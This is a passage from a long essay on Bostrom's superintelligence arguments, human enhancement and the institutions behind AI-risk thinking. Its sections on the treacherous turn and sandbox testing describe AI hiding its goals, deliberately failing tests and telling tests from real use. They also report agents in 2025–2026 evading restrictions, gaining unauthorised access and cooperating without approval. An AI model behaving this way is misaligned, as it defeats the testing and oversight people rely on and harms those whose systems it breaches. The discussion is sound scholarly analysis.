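| 1,000 times | 15 years | Just under 18 months |

Bostrom does not expect any machine to become infinitely intelligent, because physical limits would stop it. He offers both cases as illustrations and calls the formula "merely qualitative" until somebody specifies how to measure its terms.

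Under the same formula, if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the machine's extra effort cancels the extra difficulty, and intelligence grows by the same amount every year. Since self-improvement alone doesn't guarantee an explosion, Bostrom needs a separate argument that recalcitrance would be low.

### Whether improvement gets harder

Bostrom gives several reasons why AI might quickly surpass human intelligence. Programmers might be missing a single insight, so that the AI leaps past human level when they find it. He quotes Yudkowsky's suggestion that the gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein is tiny on the scale of all possible minds, so a machine could cross it in a month. A machine that read as well as a ten-year-old, but at a computer's speed, could master the Library of Congress in a few weeks. And if human-level software ran on an ordinary PC, its owners could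 expand it thousands of times over for a million dollars.

Bostrom concedes that the first human-level AI might instead need supercomputers that would be expensive to multiply. He concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely but that a slow one is possible. This concession matters more now that AI companies train their best models on enormous clusters of chips, using much of the text on the internet. A participant in the LessWrong reading group discussion *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics* already thought that these reserves of hardware and text had probably been used up, and that each could give only a single boost anyway.

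Thorstad, who challenged "Astronomical Waste", also rejects the singularity hypothesis, the claim that self-improving machines would rapidly become far more intelligent than people. He argues that its defenders have not justified their assumption of sustained growth. Good ideas usually get harder to find as a field advances. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Thorstad also argues that huge increases in computing power have often brought modest gains in performance. Chess programs' ratings, for example, have risen roughly linearly while computers have become exponentially faster.

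The chess example is weaker than it looks because a chess rating is a logarithm of a player's strength, as Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Each equal rise in the rating multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by the same factor, so progress that is linear in the rating is exponential in the odds. This is a problem for Bostrom too, since his formula describes the growth of "intelligence" without specifying a scale for measuring it.

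Bostrom's defenders have a better answer to the point about ideas, which is that a more efficient AI also supplies more researchers. Ord reviews economic models that weigh these two effects. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that the amount of computing power is fixed. The rate at which *A* grows is then proportional to:

*A*^(1 + λ − β)

Here λ measures how much output rises when more researchers work at the same time. It is 1 if doubling the researchers doubles the output, and lower if they duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is 0.7, growth is faster than exponential when β is 0.5 (an exponent of 1.2) and slower when β is 0.9 (an exponent of 0.8). Thorstad and Bostrom in effect disagree about which number is larger, and neither can settle that by argument alone.

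Ord also objects to models in which intelligence becomes infinite at a finite date. AI systems improve in rounds, because researchers have to design, train and test each new model. Suppose a system's ability is *A* and every round adds *A*². Starting from 1, it rises to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806. If each round takes six months, ability grows about 1,800-fold in two years but never becomes infinite. It could become infinite only if the rounds shrank towards zero quickly enough, which Ord thinks very unlikely. He thinks growth could plausibly speed up while AI shortened the rounds, then settle into a faster exponential, and finally level off.

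This corrects Bostrom's mathematics more than his premise. His argument depends on machines improving faster than people can respond, and Ord points out that a simple tenfold speed-up would produce ten years of progress in one.

There is now some evidence that the feedback has begun. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. This is the company's own figure, and it doesn't show that research is five times faster, since researchers also have to choose experiments and wait for chips to run them. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks that models can complete in half of their attempts. That length has doubled every three or four months since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the whole period from 2019 to 2025.

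Bostrom's premise predicts faster progress, but companies have also spent far more on chips, so AI's own contribution is hard to isolate. Ord gives two more reasons for caution. METR's measure could rise without limit if models became perfectly reliable at the tasks it uses, even if they still lacked creativity or the ability to keep learning. And without strong assumptions about how growth works, no measurement over a limited period can show whether it will explode.

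### A lead of a few months

Bostrom writes that a project far enough ahead of the others would have a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough technological and other superiority for complete world domination. He looks at six technology races between the United States and the Soviet Union. The gap between the two countries was about four years for the atomic bomb, one month for putting a person in space and five years for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. If these gaps are typical, a takeoff that lasts a few days would be over before the second project began its own.

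A lead could be decisive even in a slower takeoff. Suppose a machine takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover, and another three months to become superintelligent. A project with a six-month lead would have a superintelligence three months before its rival reached the crossover. An AI might also keep its lead more easily than a human organisation, because none of its parts would leak secrets or leave to join a competitor.

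But a technological lead isn't the same as control of the world. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years and did not conquer the Soviet Union. A superintelligence might have a much greater lead and be more willing to use it, but it would still have to turn plans into physical power while governments tried to stop it. Bostrom expected governments to try to nationalise any project that seemed close to a takeoff.

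Drexler doubted that a single machine would take control. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Bostrom's institute, he described advanced AI as a large collection of services. One might translate documents, another design chips and a third check the designs. Each would do a limited task with limited resources and then stop. Some services would develop better AI, so progress could be very rapid without any machine improving itself. People could end up with superhuman AI services in every field without creating a superhuman agent that had its own plans.

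The usual reply is that many customers want an agent. Someone who wants a machine to run a business would rather hand over the whole job than approve every step. They could also build an agent out of separate services. Drexler accepted that people could build agents, but thought they could get most of the benefits of AI without them.

Neither picture exactly fits the AI industry of 2026. Companies run millions of separate sessions, most of them short, which is close to what Drexler expected. But one general model usually handles all of them, and the same companies sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks. Agents have also cooperated with one another in ways nobody had approved, so dividing the work among many systems does not reliably keep them in check.

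### Almost any goal

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Orthogonal lines meet at right angles, and Bostrom imagines intelligence and goals as the axes of a graph on which almost every point is a possible mind. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and choosing means to ends. He argues that this skill can serve any goal, including counting the grains of sand on a beach or calculating pi forever.

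Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that strongly wanted to become unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis resembles David Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without a desire, but it doesn't depend on that view. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but Bostrom replies that the man could still be excellent at planning. Similarly, even if there are moral truths that would move any fully rational being, a machine could be extremely good at planning but lack whatever it takes to appreciate them.

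Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that the case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. A machine that could surpass people at everything would need general intelligence, which they think includes the ability to reflect on one's goals and ask whether they are worth pursuing. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve goals that are already fixed. Müller and Cannon argue that either the premises use different senses and cannot be combined, or they use the same sense and at least one of them is false.

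Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence included wisdom, which left him open to Müller and Cannon's objection. His best reply is to use "intelligence" in the instrumental sense throughout. A machine could outwit people if it predicted and planned much better than any human, whatever else it lacked. Bostrom's argument in his 2003 paper implies that it could also think about its goals without changing them, just as a person who reflects on why she loves her children doesn't usually stop loving them. This reply works if planning ability is enough to gain power over the world, which Bostrom assumes but cannot fully establish in advance. Müller and Cannon agree that purely instrumental AI could cause very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

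More basically, the thesis concerns only which minds are possible. Bostrom notes in a footnote to the 2012 paper that it doesn't make any particular combination easy to build. To argue that bad goals are likely, he adds that a simple goal would be easier to build into a machine than human values. In *Superintelligence* he also shows how an apparently sensible goal can go wrong. A machine with the goal of making people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. Like Yudkowsky's paperclip maker, it could do this even if it understood that nobody wanted it.

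Experiments support the thesis for models at current levels of ability. Researchers have trained capable models to deceive people or sabotage work, and the models kept their other skills. Nobody can test whether this would be true of a superintelligence.

### Resources and survival

A machine that only wanted to calculate pi sounds harmless. To explain why it might not be, Bostrom uses the "instrumental convergence thesis", which holds that some means are useful for such a wide range of goals that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He credits the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro with pioneering the idea in 2008. Bostrom lists five such means:

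- Self-preservation, because an agent that still exists can go on working towards its goal.
- Goal preservation, because an agent that later has different goals will stop pursuing its present ones.
- Cognitive enhancement, because better thinking leads to better decisions.
- Better technology, because it produces more of what the agent wants from the same materials.
- Resources, because matter and energy can serve almost any purpose.

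Even a modest goal could lead to endless expansion. An agent whose only goal was to make exactly 32 paperclips could never be completely certain that it had counted correctly, so it might keep acquiring equipment to check.

Bostrom qualifies nearly every item on the list. An agent might change its goals so that others would trust it to keep a bargain. It might not want more intelligence if thinking uses a lot of resources, and he gives the example of the sea squirt, which digests part of its own brain once it finds a rock to settle on. An agent with powerful rivals might find that expansion takes too many resources. The thesis is most convincing for an agent with no serious opposition, so it depends a good deal on the earlier premise about a decisive advantage.

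The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested the thesis with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence*. He imagined an agent with randomly chosen desires and asked whether rationality would still lead it to favour particular choices. He found that the agent would tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and give it more options later. He found no general tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and concluded that the results give Bostrom's fear of catastrophe weak support at best.

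Suppose an agent can go through one door and then choose between two outcomes, or go through another door that leads to a single outcome. If each of the three outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, it will take the first door two times out of three. It therefore tends to prefer having more options, but not strongly. Bostrom could reply that controlling a planet's resources gives an agent far more than one extra option, which would make the tendency much stronger. He could add that developers don't choose goals at random, but train agents for long tasks in which money, access and computing power are often useful. But a war against humanity would leave a great deal to chance, so Gallow's results also imply that most agents have a reason not to start one unless they are almost sure to win.

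Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. On one account, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more probable. A thousandth backup generator might make a machine very slightly more likely to finish its calculation, but it is not obvious that this gives the machine a reason to build one. Sharadin argues that neither this account nor one based on how well an action fits a goal supports the alarming conclusion. Bostrom can avoid the term by assuming that the machine always takes the action with the highest expected value. A tiny gain is then enough, provided that it outweighs what the machine gives up to get it. It is uncertain whether real AI systems make decisions this way.

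In 2025 and 2026, AI companies and outside evaluators reported agents that got round restrictions, gained unauthorised access and broke into other organisations' computers. Many of these agents seem to have been trying to complete an assigned task or get a better score. These incidents fit instrumental convergence, because unauthorised access was a means to an ordinary end. They are much weaker evidence that AI systems, whatever their goals, seek unlimited resources or resist being switched off.

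### Good behaviour as evidence

Bostrom thinks that testing an AI in a closed environment (a "sandbox") and releasing it only if it behaves well would fail with a sufficiently intelligent machine. An AI with dangerous goals would also behave well in the sandbox, because it could achieve more of what it wanted after its release. It might deliberately fail difficult tests to hide how capable it was. Once people could no longer stop it, it would have no reason to keep pretending. Bostrom calls this change in behavior the "treacherous turn".

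Suppose an AI is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and that a safe one always passes a safety test. If a dangerous one also always passes, a pass leaves the chance that the AI is safe at 50 per cent. If a dangerous one fails nine times out of ten, a pass raises the chance to about 91 per cent. Testing is therefore useless only against an AI that can hide its intentions almost perfectly.

An optimist can reply that machines would be clumsy at deception before they were good at it, so developers would catch the early attempts and learn from them. Bostrom answers that developers may draw the wrong lesson. He describes a future in which everyone concludes, from years of experience with driverless cars and military drones, that smarter machines are safer. He adds that a machine may have nothing to hide at first. An AI with the goal of making its sponsor happy might honestly give good advice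 for years, until it became clever enough to think of putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. Earlier tests would not have detected this plan because the AI had not yet thought of it.

Recent evidence partly supports each side. Some models can often tell a test from real use, which makes good test results less reassuring. But developers and evaluators discovered the unsanctioned behaviour of 2025 and 2026, often by reading records of what the agents had written and done. So people have had warnings, which Bostrom's definition of a treacherous turn rules out. They may not get such warnings from more capable systems, especially if developers respond by training models until the visible signs disappear.

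### Language models and the machine in the book

The AI that Bostrom imagined in 2014 differs from a large language model. He often wrote about a "seed AI" that starts with limited knowledge and a final goal in its code, and later reads the internet. A language model first learns from human writing, and its developers then train it to follow instructions and complete tasks. Nobody writes a final goal into its code, and it may not have a single final goal.

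Bostrom worried that programmers would have to define concepts such as happiness in terms a computer could use. That problem now looks smaller, because language models learn such concepts from text and can usually explain why a permanent grin isn't what people mean by happiness. But Bostrom feared that a superintelligence would understand what people meant and still pursue something else. A model's ability to explain human values doesn't prove that it will act on them.

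The orthogonality and convergence theses apply most clearly to an agent that consistently pursues a final goal. A model that only continues text, and whose behaviour changes with its instructions, is not obviously such an agent. But companies have also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, to train agents for longer tasks. Ord notes that much recent progress has come from rewards that a computer can check. This training reinforces whatever earns the reward, including methods the developers did not intend, and so makes the model more like the machines in the book.

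Bostrom remains concerned despite these differences. On his website, he writes that the birth of superintelligence is "presumably not very far off" and that people could have used the years since the book to prepare, but mostly spent them "on the couch munching potato chips". He doesn't discuss there how language models affect the argument. But his 2026 paper on timing proposes a plan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", that relies on research on the actual system, which gives experiments a larger role than the treacherous turn would suggest. He has also considered what people might owe AI systems. With Carl Shulman, a former colleague at his Oxford institute, he has written about AIs with moral status and political rights, and argues that humans and machines will need a way to live together.

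## Enhanced humans as a route to superintelligence or a protection against it

The second chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* combines his work on enhancement and AI. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a guide to the chapter for an online discussion group, lists the five routes to superintelligence he considered: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, improved biological brains, brain-computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations. Having several routes makes it more likely that people will reach superintelligence by one of them.

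Machines would probably overtake even enhanced brains in the long run. But more intelligent people might build superintelligence sooner or make it safer, and it matters a great deal which effect is larger. The answer depends partly on how much more intelligent people could become, and how soon.

### Choosing among embryos

Fertility clinics often create several embryos and implant only one. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, asked what would happen if doctors predicted each embryo's intelligence from its genes and implanted the one with the highest score. Compared with an embryo picked at random, the child's expected advantage is:

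Gain = m(*n*) × *s*

Here *n* is the number of embryos and *s* is the standard deviation of predicted IQ among siblings. The multiplier m(*n*) is the average value of the highest of *n* random draws from a bell curve, measured in standard deviations.

Shulman and Bostrom set *s* at 7.5 points. This figure can be derived from the standard deviation of IQ in the whole population, which is 15, giving a variance of 225. If a genetic score captures half of that variance, and half of the captured part lies between siblings, the score's variance among siblings is 225 × ½ × ½ = 56.25, and its standard deviation is the square root, 7.5.

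| Selection | Multiplier | Gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 |
| Best of 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 |
| Best of 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 |
| Best of 10, for five generations | 5 × 1.54 | Up to 58 |
| Best of 10, for ten generations | 10 × 1.54 | Up to 115 |

Each extra embryo adds less than the one before, so choosing from 100 embryos instead of ten would make the gain only 1.6 times as large. The last two rows add up the gains from each generation, which overstates the total because selection gradually uses up the genetic differences it relies on. An IQ of 215 also has no clear meaning, since IQ scores compare people with one another and nobody is that far above the average.

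Ten ordinary generations would take more than two centuries. Shulman had therefore proposed "iterated embryo selection", which *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper, quotes in four steps:

1. Test a number of embryos and select those with the best scores.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into eggs and sperm, within six months or less.
3. Combine the new eggs and sperm to make more embryos.
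4. Repeat until the genetic changes are large.

Ten rounds in the laboratory might then take about five years. The children would be less closely related to the couple who raised them. To avoid inbreeding, the laboratory would need to start with many donors or use part of its selection to remove harmful genes. According to *Iterated embryo selection*, an entry on an effective altruism website, the main technical obstacle is the second step, making human eggs and sperm from stem cells. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that ordinary embryo selection would probably not have drastic effects within 50 years, but that adding this technique could allow very large changes.

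### How well the scores predict

The 2014 figures depend on a genetic score that did not exist. In 2019, Karavani and colleagues estimated that the scores then available would give an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points. They also looked at real families with many children and found that the child with the highest genetic score for height was usually not the tallest.

Better scores would increase the gain, but only up to a limit. If *r* is the score's correlation with intelligence, and half the variance it captures lies between siblings, then *s* is 15 × *r*/√2. Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, calculated that scores based on common genetic variants could explain at least a third of the variance in IQ, which limits the gain from choosing the best of ten embryos to about 9 points. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical blog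 post, puts the limit at 6 points, based on a simulation of 100,000 families. Since both figures assume ten embryos, they must rest on different estimates of how well any such score could predict differences between siblings.

Companies already claim to be near the lower limit. *How to Make Superbabies*, written by an advocate of genetic enhancement, credits Heliospect's service with a gain of 3 to 7 points. Aporia's *A new polygenic score for intelligence* reports that another company's score had a correlation of 0.45 with intelligence after correction for errors in the tests, but this is not an independent check, because Aporia is a magazine that favours embryo selection. The effect within families was about 0.36, which is the relevant number because parents choose among siblings. Putting 0.36 into the formula gives 5.9 points for the best of ten, about half of what Shulman and Bostrom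 calculated. A reader of Aporia got about 7 points from an online calculator run by Herasight, a company that sells embryo screening.

In practice the gain would often be smaller. If only five of the ten embryos could have led to a birth, the multiplier falls from 1.54 to 1.16 and the gain from 5.9 points to 4.4. Aporia also reports that the new score kept only 64 per cent of its strength in a sample of black Americans. Families whose ancestors were poorly represented in the genetic data would therefore gain less.

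Nobody has followed selected embryos to adulthood to see whether they become more intelligent. *Foretelling the Future*, a medical review, describes screening for traits that depend on many genes as experimental, with most of the evidence coming from models. According to *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, professional societies have warned that such screening is not ready for clinical use, whether for disease or intelligence. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing*, a study of breast cancer scores, found that differences between embryos were usually modest and could not tell whether choosing by score would meaningfully change a child's health. Critics also raise moral objections to choosing children for their intelligence, including that it is a new form of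 eugenics.

### The emulation roadmap

Embryo selection works within the limits of a human brain, while emulation would put a human mind on hardware that can run faster and make copies. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, set out what this would take, after a workshop that brought neuroscientists and computing experts to Oxford in May 2007. They expanded the three steps that Bostrom had described for transhumanists into engineering requirements:

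- Scanning must record the whole brain in enough detail to show individual synapses. The workshop's consensus was a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, which means slicing up a preserved brain.
- Interpretation must turn the images into a database. Software has to trace each cell, find its connections, identify its type and estimate how it behaves.
- Simulation must run a model of all those cells together, with at least a rough model of a body and its surroundings.

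Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish a simulation, which only has to produce the right outward behaviour, from an emulation, which has to produce it through the same internal causes. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary left out, it would probably make something up. An emulation would have the memory itself, or report that it had none.

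Sandberg and Bostrom argued that engineers could emulate a brain without understanding how it produces thought, as long as they knew its parts and the rules by which each part affects its neighbours. The argument depends on "scale separation", their term for the assumption that below some level the fine details make no difference to what the brain does. Engineers emulating a computer chip, for example, can ignore the exact currents because only the ones and zeros matter. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledged that emulation is infeasible if brains have no such level.

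The amount of computing needed depends on that level. Most of the workshop's participants expected it to be one of the first three in the table, though two thought that early emulations might need the states or positions of protein complexes. The dates in the table are the earliest years in which Sandberg and Bostrom expected a million dollars to buy enough computing power to emulate a human brain in real time.

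| What the model includes | Operations a second | Date from supercomputer trends | Date from ordinary computer trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons that fire, and their connections | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrical activity in each part of a neuron | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| Chemical concentrations as well | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |
| Every molecule | 10⁴³ | 2111 | 2201 |

They concluded that if the electrical model was enough, human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century. The 2019 date was too early, because a machine with that much computing power can now be bought but still costs far more than a million dollars. The largest AI clusters have about a hundred times the computing power that the first row requires, and about a hundredth of what the second requires.

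### From worms and flies to people

Sandberg and Bostrom thought that computing power and money for large scanning facilities were the most likely obstacles. Zanichelli and colleagues found in 2025 that the more basic problem was a shortage of data about living brains. A complete wiring diagram, or "connectome", shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly each affects the others. Researchers have to learn that by recording and stimulating neurons in living animals. The best simultaneous recordings cover about 80 per cent of the brain in young zebrafish and half the neurons in the worm *C. elegans*, and they are usually too slow to catch individual signals.

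Mapping has gone better, and researchers now have complete connectomes of the worm and the adult fruit fly. The cost of reconstructing a neuron fell from about $16,500 in the original worm connectome to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. Researchers have mapped about one cubic millimetre of human brain, or 0.00007 per cent of the whole, and have fully checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons in that sample. At $100 each, mapping 10¹¹ human neurons would cost $10 trillion, and human neurons are harder to trace than those of young zebrafish. Zanichelli and colleagues think fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

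Some recent announcements make the field look more advanced than this. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems claimed to have connected an emulation of a fruit fly's brain, with more than 125,000 neurons, to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* pointed out that the brain model came from a 2024 paper and that the company had not released the new part, the link to the body. Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years.

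Tuthill and three colleagues (2026) showed in *The digital sphinx* how such demonstrations can mislead. They connected a worm's connectome to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements. The fly walked very realistically, although worms have no legs. The trained network can evidently supply whatever the brain model lacks, so lifelike movement is poor evidence of brain emulation. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) similarly concluded that "we have not uploaded flies" in response to a wave of videos in which fly connectomes seemed to play computer games.

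The size of a simulation also proves little. *CerebroSim* (2026) describes a simulator that handles 100 trillion synapses, but without a human connectome nobody can give it a particular person's connections. The forecasts have hardly changed. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) suggests a coarse model of a mouse brain within five years and a functional "digital twin" of the human brain in about twenty, still just before mid-century. Seventeen years after the roadmap, Zanichelli and colleagues also reported that nobody knew which biological details an emulation needs, so the assumption of scale separation remains untested.

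### Smarter people and safer machines

Some people who fear superintelligence want to enhance humans first. Their argument has five premises:

1. Making a superintelligence safe may be too hard for today's researchers.
2. Much more intelligent people would be more likely to succeed, and to notice if they had failed.
3. Genetic technology or emulation could produce such people.
4. They would be ready before anyone built a superintelligence.
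5. They would speed up work on safety more than work on dangerous AI.

In 2013, Yudkowsky's institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggested in *New Paper* that iterated embryo selection might be the only method besides emulation that could raise human intelligence enough to change the odds of getting safe AI first. But MIRI could not tell whether the odds would improve. Yudkowsky and Soares now want governments to halt work on superintelligence, and have supported using the time this would provide to make people more intelligent.

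Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, surveyed methods in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* and urged wealthy readers to fund them. He summarised the methods in a table and acknowledged that he had made up its numbers. He later co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes reproductive genetic technology. *Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents human intelligence amplification as a solution to AI safety.

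Ordinary embryo selection does little to support the third premise. If every child gained 6 IQ points, about 3.5 times as many people would have an IQ above 145, assuming IQ follows a bell curve. If only one family in a hundred used embryo selection, the number would rise by about 2 per cent. Such gains might help science over a century, but they would not produce the extraordinary minds the argument requires. Iterated selection might produce them, if genetic scores still predicted IQ so far outside the range of people whose genes scientists have studied.

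Time is the biggest difficulty. If scientists learned to make human eggs and sperm from stem cells this year, ten rounds of selection would last until 2031, and the first children would be 25 in about 2057. That wait is much longer than any in the results of Bostrom's simple timing model, though Binder's approach, which considers humanity as a whole, could justify it. Enhancement is therefore of little use as a response to AI unless governments can enforce a halt for decades.

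Enhancing adults would be faster, but according to *SRG 4*, another of the reading group's guides, Bostrom did not expect brain-computer interfaces to help healthy people much. Changing the genes of an adult brain is also harder than choosing an embryo, because the brain has already grown.

In 2013, MIRI doubted the fifth premise. It thought that many people could work in parallel on AI more easily than on making it safe, so increasing the number of clever researchers might help the dangerous work more. Suppose that, without enhancement, safety would take 40 years and superintelligence 20. For safety to come first, enhancement would have to speed up safety research more than twice as much as the rest of AI research. A halt would change this calculation, but it would have to restrain people much cleverer than those who wrote its rules.

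Emulation has a similar problem. Zanichelli and colleagues mention the hope that AI built like a human brain would be easier to align with human values. But researchers would understand parts of the brain long before they could copy a whole one, and AI companies could use that knowledge to build machines that didn't emulate anyone's brain. Sandberg and Bostrom listed such partial results among the benefits of the research. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom saw them as a reason for caution, since brain-inspired AI might arrive first and be less safe than either an emulation or an AI designed from scratch.

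Early users of enhancement would mostly be rich, and a small group with far greater abilities might make decisions about AI for everyone else. Bostrom's proposal to subsidise genetic enhancements could spread them more widely, but the argument from AI risk supports enhancing fewer people, because it requires only a few exceptional researchers.

Greater intelligence would not guarantee good intentions, though the young Yudkowsky assumed it would in machines. The assumption is safer for enhanced humans, who would still grow up in families and have mostly human emotions. But the argument requires large changes to humans, and the assumption becomes less safe as the changes get larger.

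## From mailing lists to Oxford and the AI companies

Bostrom did much of his work on enhancement, and most of his work on AI, at the Future of Humanity Institute, which he founded at Oxford in 2005. In California, Yudkowsky and his allies were finding money and readers for similar ideas, and two of their donors later invested in the AI company DeepMind. Groups like these can be connected by shared members, shared donors, or arguments that one adopts from the other. A shared donor doesn't prove that anyone borrowed an idea, since people can also pick up ideas from authors they have never met.

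The two fullest accounts of the institute rely heavily on insiders. Sandberg (2024) warns in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that his history is neither unbiased nor complete. In *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, the journalist Ough (2025) relies mainly on former staff because the university gave him only a short statement.

### An institute at Oxford

Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow at Oxford when the philosopher Julian Savulescu, who also worked on enhancement, told him that James Martin planned to pay for research there on the future. Martin was a computing entrepreneur who had written more than 100 books and produced a documentary featuring Bostrom. Bostrom took his case to the university's development office. According to institute legend, he won Martin over at a dinner, but Bostrom told Ough that there was no single turning point.

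In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. A small part of it funded Bostrom's institute, with enough to support a few people for three years. Martin thought that the twenty-first century would make or break humanity, but neither Ough nor Sandberg describes him as a transhumanist.

The institute's staff had much closer ties to the movement. Sandberg, a fellow Extropian, started work in January 2006, Hanson became a research associate, and Drexler joined in 2011. But Bostrom also hired people from outside it, including Ord, a computer scientist who had turned to philosophy.

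The institute first focused on human enhancement. It proposed on its original website to study how technology "may change human beings and transform the human condition". Its first major project, ENHANCE, ran from 2006 to 2008 with European Union funding and studied the ethics and social effects of enhancement. The institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and Sandberg admits that they did some less relevant work to pay the bills.

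In 2008 the institute held a conference on global catastrophic risks, where Yudkowsky spoke, and Bostrom co-edited a book on the subject. The enhancement project began to wind down around 2010, according to Sandberg because catastrophic risk and AI seemed more urgent and the debate about enhancement had settled into fixed positions. Bostrom had started a book on existential risk in 2009, but its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence*. The institute hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. By 2017 its stated aim was to explore "what we can do now to ensure a long flourishing future", and no longer included the phrase about changing human beings.

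In *Effective Altruism*, a critical working paper, Gleiberman (2023) sees such changes as a rebranding. She cites a 2002 strategy document in which Hughes advised transhumanists to stress safety and fair access if they wanted public support. Bostrom certainly wanted academic respectability, but he had lectured on existential risks in April 2001, before Hughes's advice, and his institute published openly on enhancement for years. The earlier hopes also persisted. Sandberg writes that he and his colleagues were generally optimistic that humanity, if it survived, could develop into "wondrous and desirable posthumanities".

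The table gives Sandberg's figures for the institute's main grants and donations.

| Source | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Martin's school at Oxford | 2006–2014 | £2.5 million |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| Private individuals | Before 2016 | £0.76 million |
| Future of Life Institute, largely with Elon Musk's money | 2015 | $1.8 million |
| European Research Council | After *Superintelligence* | €2 million |
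| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3 million |

Open Philanthropy distributed the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, according to effective altruist principles. Its 2018 grant alone was about three times what the first three sources in the table had given. For most of its first decade, the institute took members and ideas from transhumanism but got most of its money elsewhere. Its later growth depended on effective altruists.

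At its peak, just before the pandemic, the institute had about 40 staff. Its largest team grew out of an AI governance programme that Allan Dafoe set up there in 2017. Ough also reports that Jan Leike and Paul Christiano helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback after a period at the institute. In this method, people's judgements of a model's answers guide its training. Leike later led safety teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, and Dafoe moved to DeepMind. They took the institute's concerns into the companies, but the training method also made language models far more useful as products.

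### Summits and LessWrong

The Singularity Institute depended on private donors from the start. Its best-known early backer was Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. He also supported the Singularity Summit, a public conference that the institute first held at Stanford in May 2006. The speakers included Kurzweil, Bostrom, More, Drexler and Yudkowsky, several of them veterans of the Extropians' circle. The organisers also invited sceptics, such as the environmental writer Bill McKibben.

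The institute held a summit every year until 2012, when Singularity University, a training company that Kurzweil had co-founded, took over the event. In 2013 the institute, which had spent years telling a general audience that superintelligence was coming, became MIRI and concentrated on mathematical research into AI safety. It now wrote mainly for the few people who might make superintelligence safe.

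Yudkowsky reached more people through his essays. In November 2006 Bostrom's institute helped start a group blog, Overcoming Bias, where Yudkowsky and Hanson were the main writers. Yudkowsky wrote about common errors in reasoning and, increasingly, about AI. In 2009 he founded the forum LessWrong, with those essays as its core.

Some of LessWrong's ideas came directly from the transhumanist mailing lists, where Yudkowsky had first tried out the arguments about machine goals that he later developed on the site. LessWrong's readers were not necessarily transhumanists, since someone could learn about probability and bias there without being interested in cryonics.

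Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped to build Skype, came across Yudkowsky's essays in 2009. He arranged to meet Yudkowsky and, convinced by the arguments, became a major donor to the Singularity Institute. In 2012 he helped to found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, whose first executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had been an administrator at Bostrom's institute. In 2021 Tallinn led the first large investment in Anthropic.

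His later gifts to Oxford were modest. By July 2022 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes much of his money, had given Bostrom's institute nearly $250,000, according to EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute*. Open Philanthropy had given it more than $20 million.

### The DeepMind connection

Shane Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand, argued about AI with Yudkowsky and others online in the 2000s. He completed a doctoral thesis called *Machine Super Intelligence* in 2008 and won a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute's Canadian counterpart. He then met Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and games designer, at University College London, where both were studying the brain. In 2010 they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman to build general AI.

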